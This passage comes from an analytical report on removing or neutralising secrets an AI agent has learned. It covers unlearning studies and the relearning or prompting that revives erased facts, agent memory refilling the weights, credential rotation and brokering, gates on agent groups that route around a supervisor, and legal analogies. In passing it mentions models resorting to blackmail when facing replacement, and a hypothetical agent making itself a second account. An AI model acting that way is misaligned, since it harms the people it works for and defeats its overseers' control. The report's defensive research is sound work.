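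The names seem to have come back because the answers all followed a pattern, roughly "The full name of the author born in this city on this date is" and then the name. Unlearning suppressed the stock phrase more than the name, so training on other answers of the same form restored the phrase and the names with it. When Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, the model lost the names themselves, and none had returned after 50 steps. It also retained more information about the other authors, scoring 0.31 on average instead of 0.16.

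These were fine-tuned facts, and a full name is nearly impossible to guess, so the result makes the invented birth years less reassuring to an operator. The same thing could easily happen in an office, because business mail is full of repeated phrases, such as "The login for the invoice system is". A company that fine-tunes on its agents' transcripts every month would train on those phrases again after each removal.

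In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used two-layer networks in which they could see where the weights stored each learned rule. They erased one rule and then trained the network only on the others. Within 60 rounds of training, the erased rule came back in 46% of runs when they had erased it by gradient ascent, and in 83% when they had erased it by subtracting the weight changes associated with it. Almost all of the movement in the weights was straight back towards their values before the erasure, so chance changes are unlikely to explain the recovery. It probably happened because the rules shared features, so relearning one restored parts of another.

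The exception was a new network that learned from the old one using only data without the unwanted rule. Training it on the other rules never brought the erased one back. This method is closer to retraining than to adjusting the old network, and its success fits the idea that an approximate method fails when it leaves the old structure in place. Two-layer networks are far simpler than language models, though. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how harmless training can strengthen a language model's responses that contain the removed knowledge more than its other responses. The account applies to facts taught by fine-tuning, not to those learned in pretraining.

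### Methods that resist recovery better

A model's internal activations vary in many directions at once. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and carry broad features that many texts share, while a long tail of minor ones carries details. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, found that common unlearning methods mostly change the dominant directions, which later training restores fastest. Their analysis gives the share of the change in direction k that T steps of later training undo:

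Recovery(k) ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σₖ² × T)

Here σₖ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, and c is a constant. Training that undoes 90% of the change in a dominant direction undoes only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Xiao and colleagues therefore built a method that makes its changes only in the minor directions. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on facts from pretraining, measured with Deeb and Roger's test. The last column combines the new method with two earlier techniques.

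| Questions | Original model | RMU, after retraining on other facts | New combination, after the same retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 57.6% | 54.6% | 31.6% |
| Hazardous biology | 64.0% | 49.8% | 26.4% |
| Dates of events | 68.4% | 64.3% | 30.9% |

This is a large improvement over 2024. The model's score on a general exam also fell by less than 1.5 points, compared with 8 to 20 points for RMU. But Xiao and colleagues tested only whether further training could recover the removed knowledge. They didn't test the method against clever prompts, or against the numerical compression that companies often use to make models cheaper to run, which can also revive removed knowledge.

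Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *RepSelect*. Within the directions they analysed, the usual unlearning methods and training that restores knowledge both made about a third or more of their changes in the same 50 dominant directions. For their own method, the share was about 6%. After later training, their method had lowered the probability of the removed answers 4 to 40 times as much as five common methods had. It also held up well when the researchers put related examples in the prompt. They deliberately left out facts taught by fine-tuning, because these might make a method look too good, so an operator can't tell from these results how well the method would remove an agent's secrets.

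Neither comparison shows how close the result is to a model that never had the information. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), which changes the rule that converts the training signal into weight updates, does include such a model. With one common objective, the unlearned model stayed close to the never-exposed one throughout later training on a tenth of the removed data. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026), a study of databases of linked facts, argues for the same kind of comparison, with both models given the same later update. Without it, a tester can't tell whether the unlearned model has recovered an old fact or learned it from the new data.

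### Weights and memory can refill each other

These tests all examine the model alone. An agent also has a memory, and Wang and colleagues describe in *Agentic Unlearning* how a secret can move between the memory and the weights, which they call backflow. If the takeover date is removed from the weights but remains in a note, the program puts the note into the context window, the agent uses the date in a new summary, and later fine-tuning may train the model on that summary. An operator may also delete every note while the weights still hold the date, and the agent then mentions the date in an answer and saves the answer to memory.

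Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, a method from February 2026, clears the targeted information from the agent's memory before updating the model's weights, so that the update doesn't run on contaminated text. It blocks the targeted records from retrieval, uses a record of sources to find summaries and other items made from those records, and removes the items that no other record supports. It then trains the model to respond to questions about the removed material as a randomly initialised model would, with no information about the answer, while ordinary training on other data preserves its skills.

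Wang and colleagues tested this on a medical model with 100 exam questions to forget. Accuracy on questions answered from memory fell from 78% to 14%. The whole system still answered 73% of the forgotten questions correctly, down from 89%, while its accuracy on new questions was 92.5%. The 73% does not necessarily mean that the removal failed, because a medical model can often use general knowledge to answer an exam question it had not seen before. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about removing a random password, which nobody can work out from general knowledge.

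The researchers also tried to tell from the model's behaviour which questions it had trained on. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the method clears | Accuracy on forgotten questions | Score for detecting training questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 0.552 |

Clearing both the weights and the memory works best, but clearing the weights alone achieves nearly the same accuracy. The design allows each store to refill the other, but these figures suggest that the memory contributed less than the weights in this experiment.

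*Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AUBench, a benchmark that adds tools to the test. It uses the same 200 invented authors as Yoon and colleagues, with 4,000 questions, a memory store and 800 web pages that an agent can search offline. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B first learned about all 200 authors, then went through unlearning for ten of them. The benchmark scores each answer by how many words it shares with the correct one. The table gives Qwen's scores, first for the ten authors chosen for unlearning and then for the other 190. Before unlearning, Qwen scored 43.6 on the ten and 43.4 on the rest.

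| Unlearning method | Weights alone | With memory | With search | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 20.9 / 32.0 | 22.0 / 52.6 | 4.1 / 5.3 | 14.5 / 45.3 |
| KL minimisation | 16.8 / 19.1 | 30.1 / 48.8 | 14.9 / 18.7 | 36.9 / 63.0 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 21.9 / 24.7 | 27.5 / 51.6 | 10.7 / 15.1 | 18.3 / 52.8 |

KL minimisation raises the loss on the forgotten text while keeping the model's other predictions close to the original. Of the methods Lin and colleagues tested, it seemed to remove the most information when they tested the weights alone, and the least when they tested the complete agent. Adding memory raised the score for the forgotten authors in five of six cases across both models. A company that chose its unlearning method by testing the model alone could therefore choose the worst one for its agent.

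The low scores with search aren't evidence of forgetting, because the agents did almost as badly on authors they were supposed to know. After gradient difference, Qwen returned an empty answer to more than half of the questions. It's also unclear why memory raised the scores. The main text describes memory stores built from the authors' profiles, but according to a caption, they contained no record of the forgotten authors. If the caption is right, the memory can't have supplied the missing facts, and the higher scores may only reflect better-phrased answers. The main results also lack a score for a model that never learned about the authors, whose answers would still share some words with the correct ones. AUBench makes a good case for testing the whole agent, but it doesn't yet measure how much of the removed information an agent recovers through each route.

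### Reading the secret again

Unlearning weakens a model's ability to recall a fact, but the model can still use the fact if it appears in the context window. If a supplier quotes the old password in a reply, an agent that reads the email can copy the password into a login form, even if the weights hold no trace of it. This is also true of exact unlearning, because a model retrained without the mailbox can still use anything from the mailbox that is included in its context.

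Training a model to ignore the secret even when it appears in the context would be closer to setting a rule for its behaviour than to removing the information. To follow such a rule, the model or a filter around it has to recognise the secret, so something in the system must still contain information about it. For this reason, Xu and colleagues separate claims about a model from claims about a system. Evidence that the weights have changed supports only a claim about the model. An operator who wants to make a claim about the system also has to deal with notes, indexes, caches and outside copies, and check again after later updates.

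### Keeping secrets out of training

How far unlearning can revoke what a model knows depends on who controls the training. A company that fine-tuned a model itself, kept the earlier version and knows which transcripts it used can return the weights to what they would have been without the mailbox. A customer of a hosted model has to rely on the provider, because the weights are outside the customer's system boundary. Approximate unlearning makes accidental disclosure less likely, and the best methods of 2026 also make deliberate recovery much harder, but none of them justifies treating a password as unknown to the model. Unlearning also leaves saved copies of the earlier weights unchanged. Anyone who has both versions may even be able to compare them and find what was removed, as happened in work cited by Xu and colleagues.

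Leaving the text out of training avoids these problems. If a model never trained on the mailbox, neither later training nor a reworded question can recover the mailbox's contents from it, and nobody has to test for this. The operator also doesn't need to identify the four secrets, because it can exclude every transcript from the mailbox. The company loses whatever the model would have learned from that week, such as how to handle suppliers who pay late, but it could keep some of this in notes that it can read and delete.

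A company that does want to train on transcripts can filter them first, but the filter is as likely to miss the takeover date there as in the agent's notes. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence the weights during training, gives some protection against what the filter misses, but less for a secret that many records repeat. Holding transcripts for a month before training on them also helps, because an operator who discovers the password in the second week only has to delete some text.

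## Making retained knowledge useless

Making knowledge useless is often easier than erasing it, though whether it is possible depends on the secret. Keeping a secret out of training does not remove copies from an agent's notes or from emails it has already sent. But if the operator changes a database password, every copy of the old one stops working at once, including a copy in a supplier's inbox that the operator could never reach.

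### Rotation, expiry and patching

The table covers the office agent's four secrets and adds a fifth kind of knowledge, general methods and skills, such as knowing how to word a payment request so that the finance department approves it without a second check.

| What the agent knows | What makes it useless | Delay | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database password | Replacing it | Minutes if one program uses it, much longer if nobody knows how many do | The results of anything the agent did with it earlier |
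| Takeover date and price | The public announcement | Until that day | How the company values and plans its bids |
| Flaw in the payment server | A patch | Often weeks | The same flaw on other people's unpatched servers |
| Employee's diagnosis | Nothing | No end date | The fact itself |
| Methods and skills | A change in whatever the method exploits, if there is one | Depends on the method | The method, wherever nobody has made that change |

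Rotation means replacing a password or key so that the old one no longer works. This makes what the agent remembers useless, as a new code did for the safe, unless the agent can guess the new password from the old one. An agent that remembers "Invoices-2025" may well try "Invoices-2026". Rotation also can't undo earlier use. If the agent logged in on Wednesday and created a second account for itself, a new password on Friday leaves that account open.

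Until the company announces the takeover, the operator can only keep the agent away from trading accounts and outside contacts. Moving the announcement would make the agent's date wrong, but the agent would still know that a takeover was coming and at roughly what price. If the talks collapse without an announcement, the price may stay sensitive for years, because a rival bidder would like to know what the company was willing to pay.

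Patching the payment server makes the agent's knowledge of the flaw useless there, but a patch can take weeks. CIS's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's 2026 survey of data breaches, in which the typical time to fully fix critical vulnerabilities rose from 32 days to 43. In the meantime, the operator can cut the agent's network connection to the server. Other companies that run the same software remain vulnerable until they install the patch too.

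The operator cannot change the diagnosis. It can keep an agent that has read the letter from drafting that employee's appraisal or planning their shifts, and can have somebody review the agent's outgoing mail. These restrictions must last as long as the agent keeps the information. The employee could remove the leverage by telling colleagues about the illness, but that is the employee's decision.

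Methods are the hardest knowledge to make useless, but often the least urgent. The company can require a second check on every payment, which blocks that trick but leaves the agent just as good at persuasive writing. However, the twin that never saw the mailbox could probably work out many such methods by itself, so learning them there may have added little to what the agent can do.

### How fast organisations replace leaked credentials

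Rotating a password is harder when several programs use it. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) includes a training task in which a billing service's key has leaked. The agent has to create a new key, switch every program from the old key to the new one, check each program, and only then revoke the old key. The written instructions date from a time when only one service used the key, so an agent that just follows them could cut off the others. An operator who gives this job to an agent should also make sure the agent doesn't learn the new key.

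Many organisations leave leaked credentials working for years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) tracks passwords and keys that developers have accidentally published on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of those it confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and more than 64% in January 2026. GitGuardian gives a figure of 77% for credentials from 2025.

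GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it benefits from alarming figures, and its sample contains only leaks in public code. But it plausibly explains that many teams do nothing about a leaked credential because they have copied it into build systems, software images and other teams' projects, and can't replace it without risking an outage. After an attack on 6,943 machines, GitGuardian found that each credential that still worked appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

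Demir, Vekaria and other university researchers found a similar problem on websites. For *Keys on Doormats* (2026), they scanned about ten million sites and found 1,748 working credentials, which had been public for an average of 12 months. They then emailed the owners and tracked the results.

| Time after the warning | Exposures still on web pages | Credentials that still worked |
|---|---|---|
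| Start | 1,405 | 1,175 |
| 14 days | 706 | 865 |
| 172 days | 1,019 | 660 |

The owners removed credentials from their pages about twice as often as they revoked them, although removal alone doesn't protect a credential that someone has already copied or archived. Removal was also quicker, but many of the exposures had come back by the last check, probably because developers had accidentally published the same credentials again. Revocation lasted, and the number of credentials that still worked kept falling.

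Verizon's researchers found a shorter delay, a median of 94 days to deal with secrets discovered in GitHub repositories, according to ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025). An agent that remembered a password would still have about three months to use it.

These are all leaks to strangers, and many of the owners may never have seen a warning. An operator who has just withdrawn an agent's access is in a better position, because it knows which agent had access and when, but it still has to find every program that uses the password. Credentials that expire automatically avoid this search, because a token that stops working after an hour doesn't have to be rotated later.

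### Knowing what the agent read

An operator needs to know which passwords the agent may have seen in order to rotate them. Suppose ten years of mail contain sixty passwords and the agent opened messages with three of them. A reliable log lets the operator replace only those three, instead of replacing all sixty or guessing. The log also shows which other secrets the agent read, so the operator knows whom to tell, such as the team that runs the payment server and the lawyers who track who knows about the takeover.

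The log has to cover everything the agent received, not only the messages it opened. An inbox search may return the first line of each email, which could contain the password. Sub-agents need logs too. The operator shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of what it read, because the agent may omit Tuesday's email once it is no longer in the context window, yet still have the password in a file.

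A log can also give the agent another place to find the secret. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that saves each session in an append-only log, which means the program running the agent can add events but can't change old ones. The log lets a session continue after a crash. The program can also fetch earlier events from it and put them back into the model's context. This is useful for long tasks, but it means that anything the agent has read, including a secret, can return to its context.

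An operator can avoid this by keeping a separate log that the agent can't open and that lists message numbers and times instead of text. The log is useful only while the original messages exist, so the operator should go through it before deleting any mail. It shows only what the agent was exposed to. The operator usually can't check what the agent has retained and so should rotate every password the agent was exposed to.

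### Using a password without seeing it

The office agent came across the database password by accident, but many agents are given passwords for their work. Credential brokering lets an agent use a password without reading it. A separate program, the broker, keeps the password. The agent sends the broker a request naming the service it wants, and the broker checks the destination, adds the password, forwards the request and returns the answer.

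Several systems keep real credentials out of the agent's reach. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which a broker beside each agent handles the credentials and limits where and how often the agent can send requests. Docker gives the agent a placeholder, and a program outside the agent's environment substitutes the real credential. Anthropic keeps certain access tokens in a vault that code written by Claude can't reach. In an earlier design, that code ran in the same place as the credentials, so an attacker who could influence the agent could obtain them just by getting the agent to read its own settings.

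The broker does the same job as the caretaker in capability systems. The operator can end the agent's use of the database by changing one setting, and the agent has no password to remember. Rotating the password is also easier, because the operator changes it in the broker and doesn't have to search for copies. Quantum key leasing also aims to make key use revocable, but a broker runs on ordinary computers.

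Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a commercial broker in September. A program that contained no credential sent requests to GitHub through the broker, and GitHub accepted them. The researchers searched the program's settings, its files and its own view of the request, and did not find the credential. They also sent requests to websites that return whatever they receive, to check whether the broker would add the credential for the wrong destination, and it did not. All 16 security checks came out as expected.

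The researchers work for the company that makes the broker, and they ran only 16 checks. They didn't test redirects, in which an approved site passes a request on to a different address. They reported that one connection failed because the broker put the key in the wrong part of the request. This made the service unusable but didn't leak anything.

A broker doesn't stop a connected agent from misusing a service. If the database account can delete records, so can the agent. Kenney and colleagues rated the risk from connections with too many privileges at 20 out of 25 without a broker and 15 with one. These ratings are their own judgements, but the small difference makes sense because hiding a password doesn't reduce what the account can do.

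Brokering also works only for information that the agent doesn't need to understand. The agent can query a database without knowing the password because the password doesn't affect what it should ask for. It can't schedule supplier meetings around a takeover without knowing something about the date, or answer a letter about sick leave without reading it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* makes the related point that delegated work is easier to divide into separate compartments when it needs little background information.

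A broker could answer questions about a secret instead of revealing it. For example, the agent could ask whether a proposed meeting falls before the takeover without being told the takeover date. But each answer reveals some information, and nine yes-or-no answers are enough to identify any day of the year. The broker would have to limit the number of questions, which would make the agent worse at its job.

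The broker also has no control over a password that somebody pastes into an email, because it protects only the credentials that people have stored in it. The office agent's mailbox contained a credential that nobody had stored in the broker.

### Restrictions that hold despite what agents have learned

An operator can restrict what an agent does, in addition to revoking its passwords. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, apply this idea to groups of agents that keep learning. They argue that "restrictions must hold even if learned knowledge persists", so a supervisor should aim to control what the group can bring about rather than what it knows.

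The paper's example is a delivery company run by several agents. Planners work out routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out the vehicles, and repair agents keep the communication links working. At first every delivery needs a fresh route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes to it. Over time the checkers save verified routes, and the repair agents learn to restore broken links. When the supervisor later withholds routes to close a region, a checker sends a saved route to a dispatcher over a repaired link. The vehicles keep going, even though no agent has exceeded its permissions.

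Han and Boyle distinguish what created the group's ability to deliver to the region (fresh routes), what now sustains it (saved routes and repaired links), and what lets the group use it (the authority to send out vehicles). An operator could easily confuse the three. Withholding fresh routes no longer stops deliveries, because the ability doesn't depend on them any more. A gate at dispatch that accepts a request only with a current authorisation for the region can still stop them, however many routes the checkers have saved.

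The same distinction explains what happened with the office agent on Friday evening. Access to the mailbox created the agent's ability to enter the database, a notes file containing the password sustains that ability, and the database permits entry by accepting the password. Revoking access to the mailbox comes too late. Deleting the notes works only if there are no other copies, while changing the password works even if copies remain.

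To compare possible restrictions, Han and Boyle measure each one by its risk and its service. Risk is the worst-case probability that the prohibited effect still happens within a set period, allowing for a stated list of ways in which the agents might adapt. Service is the amount of useful work that continues. A restriction J is acceptable if:

Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u

Here ε is the risk ceiling, the highest risk the supervisor will accept, and u is the service floor, the least useful work it will accept. The revocability frontier is the lowest risk that any available restriction achieves at each level of service. The group remains reversible as long as at least one restriction keeps risk at or below ε and useful work at or above u.

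Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk ceiling is 1% and the service floor is 80% of normal deliveries to other regions. Withholding routes is acceptable at first, with 0.5% risk and 95% service, but its risk rises to 40% after the agents learn to save routes. A dispatch gate with 0.5% risk and 90% service would still be acceptable. Shutting the company down has no risk but delivers nothing, so it fails any floor above zero. If the supervisor has not built the gate before the agents learn to save routes, no acceptable restriction is left.

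This standard is less demanding than matching a never-exposed twin. The checkers can keep every route they have saved, and the supervisor only has to ensure that they can't use those routes to reach a closed region. This is a more realistic aim for an operator who can't find every copy of a secret. But the operator has to name the prohibited effect in advance, and a secret may have uses that nobody thought of.

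Han and Boyle acknowledge that the gate works only if every dispatch passes through it. They add that a gate is easy to design after somebody has found the way around the old restriction, but hard to design beforehand. They suggest keeping a revocability record, which lists each restriction, the evidence that it works and the changes that should prompt a new check. For the dispatch gate, one such change would be an agent passing its authority to another agent. If nobody logs that transfer, the gate may still work, but the supervisor no longer has good grounds for saying so.

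How well the idea would work for an agent's secrets depends on how many routes lead to the harm. A database has a login page and perhaps a few other entrances, and the operator can guard them all. But the diagnosis could get out in any sentence of any message, including as a hint that no filter would recognise. Having somebody read all outgoing mail before it is sent might keep the risk below the allowed maximum, but it could easily push the service below the required minimum.

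Han and Boyle offer a research agenda but have not yet run any experiments. They propose starting several copies of a group from the same point, letting each copy retain and delegate different things, and then giving them all the same order to stop. This test would show how often learning defeats a restriction and whether a lightweight gate is usually enough. The delivery story can't settle the second question because the location of its bypass was chosen for the story.

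### How the law treats people who can't forget

Courts have long dealt with people who know things they shouldn't use. The simplest legal tool is a duty of confidentiality, which lets them keep the knowledge but forbids them to disclose or exploit it. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (Title 18 of the U.S. Code) allows courts to award damages for the owner's loss and the offender's gain when someone breaches that duty by misusing a trade secret. If the misuse was wilful and malicious, a court can award up to twice that amount in additional damages.

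Employers sometimes argue that a former employee will use their secrets even if the employee promises not to. The best-known case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995; full opinion published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its pricing and marketing plans for 1995. In November 1994 he accepted a senior job at Quaker, which made the rival drink Gatorade. PepsiCo argued that he couldn't help relying on its plans when he made decisions for Quaker, though it didn't accuse him of taking a formula or a customer list.

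The trial court agreed, unless Redmond had an "uncanny ability to compartmentalize information". It also didn't trust him, because he had misled his PepsiCo colleagues about the job offer, and his own word would have been the only practical check on his conduct. It barred him from the job until the end of May 1995 and from ever disclosing PepsiCo's secrets. The appeal court upheld both orders and stressed that PepsiCo was protecting particular plans, not the general skills he had acquired there.

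This reasoning became known as the inevitable disclosure doctrine. The temporary ban could make the knowledge less useful, since plans for 1995 lose much of their value as the year goes on. Many state trade secret laws follow a model act with a similar rule, which Cundiff (2017) explains in *Getting the Remedy Just Right*. A court must end its order on request once the secret no longer exists, although it may allow a reasonable extra period.

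Support for the doctrine is now mixed. The law firm FisherBroyles (2026) considers *PepsiCo* a straightforward case and cites an earlier one in which a court issued an order without proof that the employee had disclosed anything. But under the 2016 Act, conditions on a person's new job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse and "not merely on the information the person knows". Armington and Samansky report in *An Emerging Split on the Applicability of the Inevitable Disclosure Doctrine* that federal courts disagree about whether the doctrine is compatible with this requirement.

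Recent decisions have gone against employers. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a federal court in Delaware dismissed a claim by the software company Fair Isaac against a former employee's new employer. IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Claims Become Non-Competes by Another Name* (2026) reports that a court in California, which rejects the doctrine, dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI over departing engineers and refused to keep the case open while xAI looked for the evidence it lacked.

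Lawyers face a related problem when the other side sends them privileged documents by mistake. Under Rule 26 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that receives notice of the mistake must promptly return, set aside or destroy the documents and any copies. It must also try to retrieve any it has passed on, and may not use the information until the court has decided whether the privilege applies. The ban on use is necessary because a lawyer who returns a document may still remember what it said.

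Confidentiality duties and bans on use rely mainly on deterrence. They work if the person has something to lose and somebody is likely to notice a breach. An AI agent has no money or career to lose, but the threat of damages can give its operator and supplier a reason to control it. Threatening to shut down the agent is a poor substitute, given that models in Anthropic's 2025 tests resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement.

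Other legal measures don't depend on fear. The 2016 Act lets a court seize property in extraordinary cases to stop a secret from spreading, and the court must keep any seized storage device off the internet until a hearing unless both parties agree otherwise. Returning documents removes copies, and the order against Redmond kept him out of the position where his knowledge mattered. Courts are cautious about such orders because people need to earn a living. An operator has far less reason to hesitate and can reassign an agent merely because of what it knows.

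An operator can sometimes also make an agent compartmentalise what it knows, which the court doubted Redmond could do. The operator can run the supplier work in a new session without the notes from the mailbox, as long as the secret isn't in the model's weights or in the suppliers' own messages. It can't make a supplier who received the database password by email forget it. A confidentiality agreement with that supplier may help, but the operator should change the password first.
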